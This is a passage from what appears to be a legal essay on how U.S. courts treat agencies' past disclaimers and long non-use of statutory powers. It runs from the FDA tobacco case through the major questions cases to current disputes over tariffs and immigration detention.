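He also objected to using the views of a later Congress to interpret a law from 1938. He quoted a warning from Scalia, a member of the majority, that courts should not take arguments from later legislative history seriously, "not even in a footnote" (LSU's copy). The warning is less damaging to O'Connor's opinion than it looks, because she relied mainly on enacted laws, which, unlike legislative history, can change the legal effect of earlier laws.

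The disagreement is about the difference between what Congress expected and what it enacted. In the 1980s legislators knew that smoking was addictive and that the FDA denied having power over it, and they responded with reports and warnings. They probably expected the FDA to stay out. But a law passed on that expectation does not necessarily forbid the FDA to act if the expectation turns out to be wrong. Breyer allowed that the disclaimers might have shaped the "legislative atmosphere", but he insisted that this atmosphere has no legal force unless Congress writes it into a statute.

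Breyer thought Congress had stated its position explicitly only once, in a 1997 statute that was not to be construed to affect whether the FDA had "any authority to regulate any tobacco product". This shows that Congress was then unwilling to settle the dispute. The statute is weaker evidence about the laws of 1965 to 1992, because by 1997 the FDA had issued its rule and the companies had sued.

Failed bills are even harder to interpret. In 1963 and 1965, members of Congress introduced bills to put smoking products under the Act, and between 1987 and 1989 they introduced three more to give the FDA jurisdiction. O'Connor described Congress as having rejected these bills, but she reported no votes against them, only that they did not become law.

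A bill can fail because most legislators oppose it, or because they run out of time, dislike another clause, or think the agency already has the power. In 1964 the health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, warned that the kind of amendment proposed in the 1960s bills might outlaw cigarettes altogether. Legislators who let the idea drop may have been avoiding a ban, without any view on what the existing law meant. A failed bill is therefore often about as probable whether or not the agency has the power.

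Breyer pointed out that after the FDA proposed its rule, members of Congress introduced bills to deny it power over tobacco, and that these bills also failed. He concluded that Congress had lacked the votes to settle the question either way.

O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court that the majority did not rely on the failed bills in finding ratification. But she described them at length, and in the last part of the opinion listed Congress's rejection of such proposals among the reasons not to defer to the FDA. The failed bills very likely influenced how she read the laws that did pass.

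### New evidence and a change of mind

Breyer began his reading with the breadth of the text. The FDA's drafters had wanted to reach products that did not treat disease, particularly slimming preparations. Nicotine suppresses appetite, calms and stimulates, and the FDA already regulated products with such effects. The companies warned that a literal reading of the definition of a device would cover air conditioners and thermal pajamas. Breyer replied that the text suggests a limit for drugs, which must work through chemical action in the body, as nicotine does.

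Breyer did not think it mattered that nobody in 1938 had expected the FDA to regulate cigarettes. He thought a broad grant of power naturally leads to uses its drafters did not foresee. O'Connor thought tobacco was too important economically and politically for Congress to have included it without discussion.

Breyer then argued that the old disclaimers had been conditional. The FDA had usually said that cigarettes were not drugs because their makers did not claim any effect on health. He took this to mean that the agency could not prove the makers' intent. He compared this to an agency saying that it cannot regulate a substance unless people treat it as food. If the agency later learns that people eat the substance, its earlier statement does not prevent it from regulating the substance.

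By his account, the evidence had changed. In the early 1990s the FDA obtained internal company documents about nicotine. In one from 1972, a Philip Morris scientist urged executives to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". A 1980 Brown & Williamson study attributed smoking behavior to smokers' pharmacological response to nicotine. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies still testified publicly that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

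The documents explain only part of the FDA's change. The 1977 petition had already argued that nicotine was addictive and that makers could be taken to intend its effects because consumers smoked to get them. The FDA answered that it had always treated cigarettes as drugs only when sellers made health claims. In 1996 it accepted the argument from consumer use and cited the documents as further evidence. Its earlier position had therefore rested partly on its reading of the law, and new facts alone could not justify abandoning that reading.

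O'Connor went further and called the old position "essentially unconditional", with an exception only for products sold with therapeutic claims. Edwards's and Brandt's statements support her, since both said the subject belonged to Congress. The statements made before the 1965 law fit Breyer's account better, because officials tied them to the absence of therapeutic claims.

Breyer also defended the FDA's right to change its mind for reasons of policy. Agreement about the health risks had grown, and a new administration took a different attitude to regulation. He quoted an earlier opinion by Rehnquist, who had called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider its policies. Breyer answered the worry that elected legislators should make so large a decision by saying that voters would hold the president responsible for it. O'Connor replied that political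 accountability does not replace a grant of power from Congress.

The two sides agreed that the FDA could abandon its old reading of the 1938 Act, but disagreed about whether Congress had since made that reading law. Breyer's account of the new evidence is a good answer to the argument that the disclaimers were an expert's admission. It is a weaker answer to the argument that Congress ratified the old reading, because documents the FDA found in the 1990s could not change what Congress had already enacted.

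### Two disclaimers that did not bind

The U.S. Supreme Court had given a disclaimer much less weight in 1954, in *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Wisconsin*. The case involved the same exemption for "the production or gathering of natural gas" under which the Federal Power Commission had lost *Panhandle Eastern* five years earlier. Phillips produced or bought gas and sold it to five interstate pipeline companies, which resold it in fourteen states. The Commission investigated and decided that it could not regulate Phillips's prices, because it considered the sales part of gathering. The court of appeals disagreed. The Commission then joined Phillips and several gas-producing states in asking the justices to restore its finding that it had no jurisdiction.

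Justice Sherman Minton, writing for the majority, held that the Commission had the power. The Natural Gas Act covered anyone who sold gas "in interstate commerce" for resale, and gathering ended before Phillips made its sales. The Court had already approved federal control over similar sales in 1947. Congress had passed the Act to regulate interstate wholesale prices because the Constitution, as courts then read it, prevented the states from doing so.

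The parties defending the disclaimer argued that the Commission had held its view consistently. Minton questioned that claim in a footnote, citing the Commission's own conflicting orders and briefs, and added that "even consistent error is still error". He also cited an article whose title attributed the Commission's "abnegation" to "congressional coercion". If officials deny a power because powerful legislators want them to, the denial is weak evidence of what they think the statute means.

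Minton treated the disclaimer purely as an expert's admission, and he thought that the text and earlier decisions outweighed it. Congress had not ratified the Commission's view, because it had passed no law that depended on that view. Bills to exempt independent producers like Phillips had repeatedly failed, and Minton refused to exempt them through what he called a strained reading. He gave those bills too much weight, because they are ambiguous for the same reasons as the failed tobacco bills.

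The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968) concerned an agency that had doubted its power and asked Congress for it. Early cable systems picked up television broadcasts and sent them by wire to subscribers. In 1959 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that cable was "related to interstate transmission" but said it would recommend legislation rather than regulate cable itself. Congress did not pass the proposed law. The industry then grew rapidly, and the FCC began to regulate it under the Communications Act of 1934. The case began when a San Diego broadcaster complained that cable systems were bringing in Los Angeles stations and hurting its own station.

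The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable despite the failed request. In 1972 a plurality of the Court described that decision as allowing regulation of cable at least where it was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibilities for television. In his tobacco dissent, Breyer cited the cable case for the point that a failed request does not prove that an agency did not already have the power, which is close to what Douglas had argued in *Bunte Brothers*.

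The FCC's statement was also a weaker disclaimer than the FDA's. An agency can say that it does not intend to regulate an industry and would prefer a new law without saying that the old law excludes the industry. It may only want detailed rules from Congress before it acts. The FCC's finding that cable was related to interstate transmission even gave it part of an argument for jurisdiction.

The tobacco case differs from the gas and cable cases mainly because Congress passed tobacco laws after the FDA's disclaimers. Congress had enacted neither the exemption for gas producers nor the cable legislation, so those agencies' denials could count only as evidence about the original statutes. After the FDA's denials, Congress passed six laws, and one of their central provisions was hard to reconcile with ordinary FDA regulation. Without those laws, the FDA's disclaimers would have been stronger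 evidence than the other agencies' because they were more consistent, but a court could still have set them aside as Minton did.

In 2009, nine years after the decision, Congress expressly gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act (International Legal Consortium, *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*).

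## How the "unheralded power" test works

In the tobacco case, the FDA's old denials mattered mainly because Congress had legislated with them in mind. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that courts are typically skeptical when an agency finds an "unheralded power" over much of the economy in an old statute, and that they expect Congress to grant such a power clearly. Under this approach, a challenger does not have to show that Congress relied on the agency's earlier position. Over the next nine years, the Court developed this remark into a test that helps decide how much proof an agency must give that Congress granted it a power.

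### Car exhaust and building permits

The Clean Air Act regulates vehicles in one part and stationary sources, such as factories and power plants, in others. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) held that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Act's general definition, so EPA could regulate greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles if it judged that they contribute to climate change. EPA made that judgment in 2009, and its greenhouse gas standards for cars and light trucks took effect in January 2011.

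Two permit programs for stationary sources also use the phrase "any air pollutant". Prevention of Significant Deterioration requires a permit to build or modify a "major emitting facility", which is one that could emit 250 tons a year of any air pollutant, or 100 tons for certain types of plant. To get the permit, the owner must meet limits based on the "best available control technology" for each pollutant that the Act regulates. Title V requires an operating permit for any source that could emit 100 tons a year of any air pollutant. It gathers all of a source's legal duties into one document and generally adds no new pollution controls.

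EPA reasoned from the car standards to the permits in three steps:

1. Since 1978 it had read "any air pollutant" in the construction program to mean any pollutant regulated under the Act, and it later read Title V the same way.
2. The car standards made greenhouse gases a regulated pollutant.
3. Every stationary source that could emit 100 or 250 tons of them a year therefore needed a permit.

For a pollutant like sulfur dioxide, those thresholds cover large industrial plants. Greenhouse gases are emitted in far greater quantities, so EPA expected the same thresholds to cover hotels, large shops and office buildings. The Supreme Court repeated the agency's estimates of the effects.

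| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Annual cost of administering construction permits | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Annual cost of administering operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

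EPA also predicted decade-long delays for construction permits, and permitting costs of $147 billion for the sources that Title V would newly cover.

The agency thought the Act required it to cover greenhouse gases, so it raised the thresholds. Under its Tailoring Rule, a source would need a permit because of its greenhouse gases only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons of them a year. EPA said it might lower that figure later, though not below 50,000 tons in the next stage, and promised to revisit the small sources by 2016.

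### What EPA lost and what it won

Five justices rejected this scheme. Scalia first denied that the Act compelled it. EPA had long given "any air pollutant" and similar phrases narrower meanings where a particular program called for them. In a program to protect visibility, for example, it counted only pollutants that impair visibility. EPA could have left greenhouse gases out of the permit triggers in the same way.

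Scalia then held that the Act did not even permit EPA's reading. An applicant for a construction permit must produce a detailed scientific analysis of the project's effects, and the permitting authority, usually a state, must hold a public hearing and decide within a year. Congress had designed that process for a fairly small number of large sources. EPA had admitted that the expanded programs would be "unrecognizable to the Congress that designed" them. Scalia called it unreasonable, "not to say outrageous", for an agency to claim a power while conceding that the statute was not meant to grant it.

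The Supreme Court also refused to let EPA save its reading by replacing the Act's thresholds of 100 or 250 tons with 100,000 tons, because the Act's numbers were unambiguous. EPA could not have solved the problem by choosing not to enforce the requirements against small sources. The Act lets private citizens sue violators, with penalties of up to $37,500 a day, so the owner of a small building would have been at risk unless EPA changed the legal duty.

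Breyer dissented on this point with three other justices. He agreed that requiring permits at 250 tons of carbon dioxide would be absurd, but he preferred to read an unwritten exception for small emitters into the words "any source." Congress had set the threshold to spare small sources, he argued, and a Senate report had mentioned a junior college's new heating plant as something the program should not burden. His reading fits that purpose better than the majority's, which also exempted large emitters of greenhouse gases if they emitted little else. But his unwritten exception is hard to accept, because it could exempt a source emitting 90,000 tons from a law that sets the threshold at 250.

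The sentence about unheralded power comes late in this argument, after several pages on the design of the permit programs. EPA's earlier non-use of the power proved almost nothing, even though this case gave the test its vocabulary. The agency had always tied construction permits to regulated pollutants, and it did not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act until the car standards, so it had no earlier occasion to demand these permits. The poor fit between greenhouse gases and the permit programs was much better evidence against the power, and its strength did not depend on the statute's age.

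EPA won the other half of the case by seven votes to two. Some plants needed construction permits anyway because of their conventional pollutants, and EPA wanted these "anyway" sources to use the best available control technology for greenhouse gases too. The government told the justices that such plants produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources. The extra sources that EPA wanted to add under its 100,000-ton rule produced 3 percent.

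Scalia thought the text was much clearer here, since the Act requires the technology for "each pollutant subject to regulation". The challengers warned that regulators would control even the light bulbs in the factory cafeteria. Scalia answered that existing limits on the requirement would help prevent this. Regulators could not use it, for instance, to order a fundamental redesign of a plant or to cut the plant's demand for power from the grid. EPA could apply the requirement only to plants that emitted more than a trivial amount of greenhouse gases, and it had to justify the threshold it chose.

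This was also a new use of old statutory language, because EPA had not applied the technology requirement to greenhouse gases before 2011. The Supreme Court accepted it partly because it meant "moderately increasing the demands" on plants that EPA already regulated, rather than regulating millions of new ones. Evidently, the Court did not find a first use suspicious by itself.

Scholars noticed the unheralded power sentence at once. Heinzerling's *The Power Canons* stated it as a rule that courts will be skeptical when an agency uses a long-existing statute to claim new authority in a matter of great economic and political significance. Leiter (2014), in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, complained that the majority had invented a presumption and had taken from agencies the job of resolving ambiguities that Congress left to them. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, since O'Connor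 had already said in the tobacco case that the history and breadth of an agency's claim could be a reason to hesitate. The second relied on *Chevron*, so it lost most of its force when the Court overruled that decision in 2024.

### Evictions and vaccines

The next two cases arose from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed a nationwide moratorium on many evictions, relying on a 1944 statute that allows measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. Federal health officials had mostly used that provision to quarantine infected people and to ban the import or sale of animals that carry disease. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the moratorium take effect, and found that no earlier regulation under the provision came close to it in size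 or scope. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), Roberts listed the moratorium's "sheer scope" and "unprecedented" nature among the reasons for the 2021 decision, along with the fact that Congress had extended the moratorium once and then let it lapse.

The CDC's silence since 1944 is stronger evidence than EPA's was in *Utility Air*, because outbreaks of disease happen regularly. But it is still not very strong, since few of those outbreaks gave the government a serious reason to keep tens of millions of people in their homes. The text was a bigger problem for the agency. The provision goes on to list measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and a ban on evictions looks out of place among them.

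The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace dangers, then required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested weekly. The rule covered 84 million people. OSHA issued it under a 1970 law that allows emergency standards when workers face a grave danger. It had issued nine such standards before the pandemic, most of them about toxic substances. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the majority blocked the rule and found it "telling" that OSHA had never adopted a broad public health regulation of this kind in half a century.

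OSHA had a partial precedent in its 1991 rule requiring employers to offer the hepatitis B vaccine to workers who might come into contact with infected blood. That rule dealt with a danger that certain jobs create, while people can catch COVID-19 anywhere, and this difference was central to the majority's reasoning. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the justices allowed a vaccine requirement for health workers that was also new. The length of time an agency had gone without using a power therefore cannot have decided these cases alone.

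### The power plant case and the mercury rule

*West Virginia* contains the fullest argument about an agency's record. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act covers existing sources of pollutants that the Act's other main programs don't cover. EPA had used it only a handful of times since 1970, for four pollutants from five kinds of source. The "best system of emission reduction" was a filter called a fiber mist eliminator for acid mist from sulfuric acid plants, and a flare that burned off the gases from landfills.

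The 2015 Clean Power Plan had three parts, which EPA called building blocks. The first, improving the efficiency of coal plants, resembled the earlier rules. The other two moved production from coal to natural gas, and from both to sources such as wind and solar. EPA projected that coal's share of American electricity could fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030. It then set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them by cleaning up its own operations. A plant's owner would have to produce less, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere, or buy credits from someone who had cut emissions. The limits for existing plants were stricter than those EPA issued for new plants on the same day.

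The government cited a 2005 rule on mercury from power plants as precedent for the Clean Power Plan. That rule included a cap-and-trade program, in which regulators limit total emissions and companies buy and sell allowances to emit. Roberts replied for the Supreme Court majority that EPA had still calculated the mercury cap from what plants could achieve by installing wet scrubbers, which remove pollutants from exhaust gas. Trading was only a way to comply with that cap, whereas the Clean Power Plan based the limit itself on shifting production.

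Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Breyer and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought this distinction much too fine. EPA had called cap-and-trade the "best system" for mercury. Trading let the agency set a stricter cap, because a plant that could not afford scrubbers could buy allowances instead. Trading had therefore affected the limit as well as the means of complying with it. Kagan added that EPA could have reached much the same result in 2015 by basing its limits on expensive carbon-capture equipment and letting plants trade instead of installing it. She also cited a 1990s rule that let states use trading to control pollution from waste incinerators.

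Kagan's argument makes it hard to say that EPA had never relied on trading under section 111, but it is less helpful in showing what Congress granted. The mercury rule came thirty-five years after the provision, its legality was controversial from the start, and a court struck it down in 2008 on other grounds. Roberts had older evidence from 1975, when EPA wrote in its first rulemaking under section 111(d) that Congress had intended "a technology-based approach". EPA wrote this soon enough after the drafting for it to be some evidence of how informed officials first read the words, though those officials had not faced the carbon dioxide problem and were not deciding whether other approaches were forbidden.

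EPA also had fewer occasions to use the power than forty-five years might suggest. It issued several rules for power plants under section 111 during that time, but scrubbers and similar equipment worked for the pollutants in those rules. For carbon dioxide, EPA found that improving individual plants would achieve only small reductions. Even if EPA had the power to shift production, it would have had much less reason to use it earlier.

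The disagreement over the mercury rule depends on how broadly to describe a power when looking for earlier examples of it. EPA had used trading to reduce pollution for decades, but it had never set a limit that plants could meet only by changing the national mix of energy sources. Almost any agency action is new if described narrowly enough and familiar if described broadly enough. A better way to choose a description would be to ask whether the earlier action depended on the same reading of the statute. An earlier rule that would have been lawful on the challengers' reading doesn't show that officials believed they had the wider power. On that approach, the landfill and acid mist rules don't help EPA, and the mercury rule helps it only to the extent that trading made the cap stricter.

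Kagan also disputed the plan's size. The plan never took effect, yet the power industry exceeded the national target it set, largely by shifting production for commercial reasons. The administration that repealed the plan in 2019 had said there would likely be no difference between having the plan and not having it. This is good evidence that the 2015 targets were moderate, but it doesn't fully answer Roberts's worry about what EPA could demand next if its reading was right. Kagan replied that the statute requires EPA to consider cost and energy needs, and that ordinary technological rules could be just as drastic if those limits did not work.

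### Student loans and a looser idea of novelty

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Department of Education had used its power many times. The HEROES Act of 2003 allows the secretary of education to "waive or modify" federal student aid rules to protect borrowers affected by a war or national emergency. Earlier secretaries had used it mostly for small changes, such as relaxing paperwork requirements. During the pandemic, the department also used it to suspend loan payments and interest for borrowers across the country. In 2022 the secretary relied on the same words to cancel about $430 billion in debt.

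Six justices held that the Act did not authorize the cancellation. Roberts's majority opinion first concluded from the text that "modify" means making moderate changes, not creating a new program. He then described the earlier uses of the Act as modest and narrow, and observed that no secretary had claimed power on this scale under it before. The government could not point to the clear authorization that such a claim would need.

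Non-use has a looser meaning here than in *Bunte Brothers*. The FTC had never regulated local sales at all, while the Department of Education had waived and modified loan rules for almost twenty years but had never made a change this large. This is weaker evidence of what officials believed, because an official who thinks a power is broad may still use it sparingly when the problems are small. The payment suspension weakens the inference further, since it showed that officials were willing to use the Act for expensive relief in a national emergency.

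### Novelty as a trigger

In 1941, Frankfurter treated the FTC's silence only as making one reading of the statute less probable. Roberts quoted his sentence about officials "alert to exercise" a power in *West Virginia*, but at a preliminary step, while explaining why it was a major questions case. Once he had decided that it was, EPA needed "clear congressional authorization". Frankfurter's words were about whether Congress had "actually conferred" the power, which is the final question in such a case.

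Kagan objected in the Supreme Court that the new order made the statute secondary. She noted that the majority did not seriously discuss the meaning of section 111 until page 27 of a 30-page opinion. She read the earlier cases as ordinary interpretation. In each, she said, the agency had acted outside its expertise and its claim had conflicted with other parts of the statute. Her account of the conflict is convincing for *Utility Air*, where EPA had to change numbers in the Act. Her point about expertise is less convincing there, since air pollution from buildings is a familiar subject for EPA.

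The majority did not say precisely what makes a case major. In *Unheralded and Transformative* (2022), Natasha Brunstein and Donald Goodson proposed two requirements, taken from the sentence in which Roberts applied *Utility Air* to the Clean Power Plan. The claimed power must be unheralded, which a court decides by comparing it with the agency's earlier actions. It must also be transformative, meaning it would greatly expand or change the agency's authority. On their reading, a rule's cost or political importance is not enough to make a case major, and an agency can avoid the stricter test by showing that either requirement is not met.

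This explains the result for "anyway" sources, where the use was new but EPA's authority hardly changed. It would also protect large powers that agencies have used openly for decades. The student loan case challenges it, however. If a power counts as unheralded whenever the agency has never used it on the same scale, then every very large action is unheralded by definition. The first requirement would add nothing, and a long record under a statute would do little to help an agency.

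Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia*, which Justice Samuel Alito joined, sorts a longer list under two questions. The first is whether the doctrine applies. Gorsuch thought it does when an agency claims to resolve a matter of great political significance, and when it seeks to regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in private spending. He added that it may apply when an agency intrudes on an area that belongs to state law, but he did not list non-use among these triggers.

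His second question is whether Congress has authorized the action clearly enough, and for this he gave four clues:

- **The place of the provision in the statute.** Vague language or a minor gap-filling provision is unlikely to contain a great power.
- **The age and focus of the statute.** An old law aimed at one problem may be a poor source of authority over a different one.
- **The agency's past interpretations.** An early and long-held reading deserves some weight, and a long failure to claim the power counts against it.
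- **The agency's expertise.** Congress is unlikely to assign a decision to officials who know little about the subject.

The second and third clues overlap. If a statute is old and the problem is new, the agency will normally have no record of using the statute against that problem. A judge who treats the statute's age and the lack of past use as separate clues may therefore be counting the same fact twice.

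### Counting the same fact twice

A more serious overlap is between the two questions. Writing for the Supreme Court, Roberts used EPA's record to show that the case was extraordinary. When he later asked whether the text clearly authorized EPA's action, he called it "pertinent" that EPA had acted for four decades as if its power were limited to improving individual sources. Gorsuch discussed past practice only under the second question. A lower court that follows both opinions can easily use the same history of non-use to demand stronger proof of authority and then to find the agency's proof too weak.

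Suppose the text alone makes it 80 percent likely that Congress granted a power, and the agency's silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The silence then lowers the probability of a grant to about 67 percent. That is enough in an ordinary case, where an agency needs only to be more likely right than wrong, but it would fall short of clear authorization, which might mean something like 75 percent.

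| How the court uses the silence | Probability of a grant | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80% | above 50% | Agency wins |
| Only as evidence of meaning | 67% | above 50% | Agency wins |
| Only to raise the standard | 80% | above 75% | Agency wins |
| For both purposes | 67% | above 75% | Agency loses |

The figures are invented, and no court has assigned a percentage to clear authorization. But they show that an agency can win if a court uses its history in only one of these two ways, and still lose if the court uses it in both.

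Defenders of the doctrine can reply that whether a question is major and what the statute means are different questions, and that one fact may properly bear on both. Gorsuch made this argument about failed bills, writing that the Court had used them only to decide whether a question was major, never what the statute meant. The same division would work for non-use, but courts would have to ignore the agency's record of non-use when they interpret the text, and neither Roberts nor Gorsuch did that.

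Defenders of the doctrine could also let the size of a power alone raise the standard, since mistakes about enormous powers do serious harm, and treat long non-use only as evidence of what the statute means. But a court would then have to demand clear words for large powers that agencies have used for generations. Few defenders would welcome that, and one way to avoid it is to keep considering novelty when deciding whether to raise the standard.

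The best defense of counting an agency's long silence twice is probably that silence can make a mistake more harmful as well as make the agency less likely to be right. People build power plants, sign leases and make loans on the understanding that an agency lacks a certain power. If a court wrongly upholds the power after fifty years, it upsets more of those plans than it would have in the first year. But Roberts based the stricter standard on the separation of powers and on how Congress usually legislates, not on reliance. Neither of his two reasons obviously becomes stronger because an agency waited.

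Barrett's version of the doctrine largely avoids the problem. In her view, history is part of the context in which a reader understands the words, as in her example of a babysitter with a parent's credit card, so a judge weighs it once along with everything else. The extra weight may not have changed the result in *West Virginia*. Roberts called the word "system" "an empty vessel" without its context, and he would have found no clear authorization in it even without mentioning the four decades a second time.

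## When clear text outweighs long disuse

Roberts could give EPA's record so much weight in *West Virginia* because he thought the word "system" by itself did very little to define the agency's power. Under other statutes, whose wording resolves the question almost completely, the Supreme Court has let officials use powers that their predecessors had not used for decades.

### Salt, restaurants and car paint

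*Morton Salt* (1950) began with a Federal Trade Commission order against a group of salt producers over their pricing. A court enforced the order, and the Commission later demanded detailed reports on how the companies were complying. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Commission require "special reports" from corporations, but the Commission had not used that provision to check compliance with a court's decree. The companies argued that it therefore had no power to do so.

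Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, accepted that long disuse "well may call for close scrutiny" of whether a power exists, but said that powers Congress has granted "are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant". Douglas had pointed out in *Bunte Brothers* that an agency may have practical reasons to wait. Jackson added that years of unchallenged use cannot give an agency a power it was never granted.

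Three years later, the District of Columbia acts in *Thompson* needed hardly any scrutiny, because they named restaurants and set the penalty at a $100 fine and the loss of the owner's license for a year.

The text was less obvious in *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1957). Between 1917 and 1919 the chemical company du Pont bought about 23 percent of General Motors, which later bought roughly two-thirds of its car finishes from du Pont. In 1949 the government sued under section 7 of the Clayton Act. The 1914 version of that section forbade a company to buy stock in another if the purchase might substantially lessen competition between the two, restrain commerce, or tend to create a monopoly. Du Pont supplied General Motors but did not compete with it, and in the thirty-five years before the suit the government had never used section 7 against a purchase of that kind.

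Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the six justices who took part, relied on the word "or". Only the first of the forbidden effects concerned competition between the acquiring and acquired companies, so the other two could apply to a purchase by a supplier. He held that the FTC's failure to act was not a binding interpretation of the statute. The Commission had also said that the section did not cover such purchases, but in a 1955 report, six years after the government sued, which is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 1914. Justice Harold Burton dissented, joined by Frankfurter.

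*BankAmerica* concerned another section of the same law. Burger acknowledged there that mere inaction does not bind the government, but he still treated sixty years of it as evidence against the power. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because each majority had already decided which side had the better reading of the text. The government's long inaction was consistent with that reading in *BankAmerica* but not in *du Pont*.

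When only one reading of a statute is plausible, long disuse does little to change the conclusion. If the text alone makes a grant 99 percent likely, even disuse with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers that only to about 91 percent. Courts usually go further and stop considering practice altogether once they find the text plain. They have decent reasons, since the public can learn what a statute says more easily than what an agency usually does, and officials should not be able to amend a law by neglecting it. But a great deal then depends on when a judge is willing to call a text plain.

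### An express power that no president had used

Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 expressly provides for a temporary surcharge on imports, of up to 15 percent and for up to 150 days unless Congress extends it, to deal with "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". No president used this power for more than fifty years. Donald Trump then invoked it in February 2026, on the day the Supreme Court rejected his earlier tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

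The section expressly gives presidents the power to impose such a surcharge and sets its size and length, so disuse can't show that they lack that power. Changed circumstances also explain the disuse. Congress wrote the section soon after fixed exchange rates collapsed, to address balance-of-payments crises that became much rarer once the dollar floated.

The Court of International Trade treated Section 122 as fully in force before anyone had used it. In *V.O.S. Selections v. Trump* (2025), an earlier stage of the tariff litigation, the court relied partly on that section to reject a broader claim of presidential power. It reasoned that Congress had dealt with trade deficits in Section 122, within strict limits, and that the president could not avoid those limits by using emergency powers.

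History matters more in deciding when Section 122 applies than in deciding what power it grants. A country's trade deficit and its balance-of-payments deficit are different measures, and the Justice Department relied on that difference in 2025 while defending the emergency tariffs. It told an appeals court that Section 122 had no obvious application to them. The department's lawyers needed to explain why the president had not used the narrower statute, so their disclaimer deserves less weight than a statement made with nothing at stake. It is still relevant because the meaning of "balance-of-payments deficit" is open to argument, unlike the 15 percent limit.

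### Two ways to detain

Both sides in the current dispute over immigration detention say the plain text supports them. The dispute concerns people who crossed the border without inspection, sometimes decades before immigration officers arrested them inside the country. The government says a 1996 law requires it to hold them until their deportation cases end. The detainees say they may ask an immigration judge for release on bond, as people in their position had done for nearly thirty years.

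Two neighboring provisions of the immigration code could apply.

| | 8 U.S.C. § 1225(b)(2)(A) | 8 U.S.C. § 1226(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | An "applicant for admission", if an officer finds that "an alien seeking admission" is not clearly entitled to enter | Anyone arrested on a warrant while the government decides whether to remove them |
| Detention | "shall be detained" | Officials may detain or release |
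| Bond | No provision for it | At least $1,500 |

Before 1996, the law treated people who evaded inspection better than people who presented themselves at the border. Those stopped at a port of entry had to stay in custody, while those arrested months or years after entering without inspection could seek bond. To reduce this difference, Congress provided that anyone present in the country without having been lawfully admitted "shall be deemed" an applicant for admission, even if they never applied.

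The detainees accept that this definition covers them but deny that they are also "seeking admission", which they take to mean actively trying to enter lawfully. From 1997 until 2025 the government applied § 1226(a) to people in their position. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began holding such people under § 1225 instead, and the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department's appeals body, adopted the new reading that year.

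### The Fifth Circuit sets practice aside

The first full appellate ruling on the question favored the government, by two votes to one. The detainees were two Mexican citizens who had entered in 2001 and 2009. In *Buenrostro-Mendez v. Bondi*, Judge Jones (2026) reasoned that anyone who applies for something is seeking it, as a college applicant seeks admission until the college decides. She cited a nearby subsection that requires inspection of people "who are applicants for admission or otherwise seeking admission". She thought the word "otherwise" makes applicants one kind of people seeking admission, just as "bike, jog, or otherwise exercise" makes jogging a kind of exercise. She saw any overlap between the two phrases as no reason to rewrite the statute, since Congress often repeats itself.

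Jones gave the history little attention, writing that past practice "has little to do with the statute's text". She cited *Pereira v. Sessions* (2018), in which the Supreme Court rejected a long-standing form of deportation notice because it left out the time and place that the statute required. The principle is sound and close to Jackson's remark that unchallenged use cannot create a power, but it applies only once a court has found that the text contradicts the practice.

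Jones also argued that earlier administrations had merely used "less than their full enforcement authority". That would be a good answer if § 1225 granted a power, but on her reading it imposes a duty, because the people it covers "shall be detained". Officials leave powers unused for many reasons, but they have fewer reasons to disregard a command for twenty-eight years while holding the bond hearings it rules out. Jones conceded in a footnote that whether the executive could validly decline to carry out a mandatory provision was "another matter".

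A shortage of detention space is the best explanation for why officials might have had this power but not used it. About two million people who had entered without inspection were living in the country around 1996, and no government could have held them all. The shortage explains why officials would release people, but not why they would say that the law made those people eligible for bond.

In March 1997, within months of the law's passage, the government announced that "despite being applicants for admission", people present without admission would be eligible for bond. Jones read this as a concession that those people fell within § 1225. The announcement seems to fit the detainees' argument better, because they too accept that they are applicants and deny only that this status decides their detention.

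She had stronger evidence in a regulation from the same year. It provides that a person who entered without inspection but has been in the country continuously for two years "shall be detained in accordance with section 235(b)(2)", the original number of § 1225(b)(2). The dissent answered that the regulation belongs to a set of rules on expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure. The regulation's wording still supports the government, so the written record from 1997 is more mixed than the practice that followed.

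### The dissent and the other circuits

Judge Dana Douglas, dissenting in *Buenrostro-Mendez*, conceded that practice cannot override clear language. But she thought the language was clearly against the government, or at best doubtful, and that history should then count. She quoted the line from *Bunte Brothers* about officials alert to exercise a power, and called the government's reading an elephant in a mousehole, the Supreme Court's image for a huge power hidden in a minor clause. She distinguished *Pereira* on the ground that the statute there was "crystal clear" on a detailed point of procedure.

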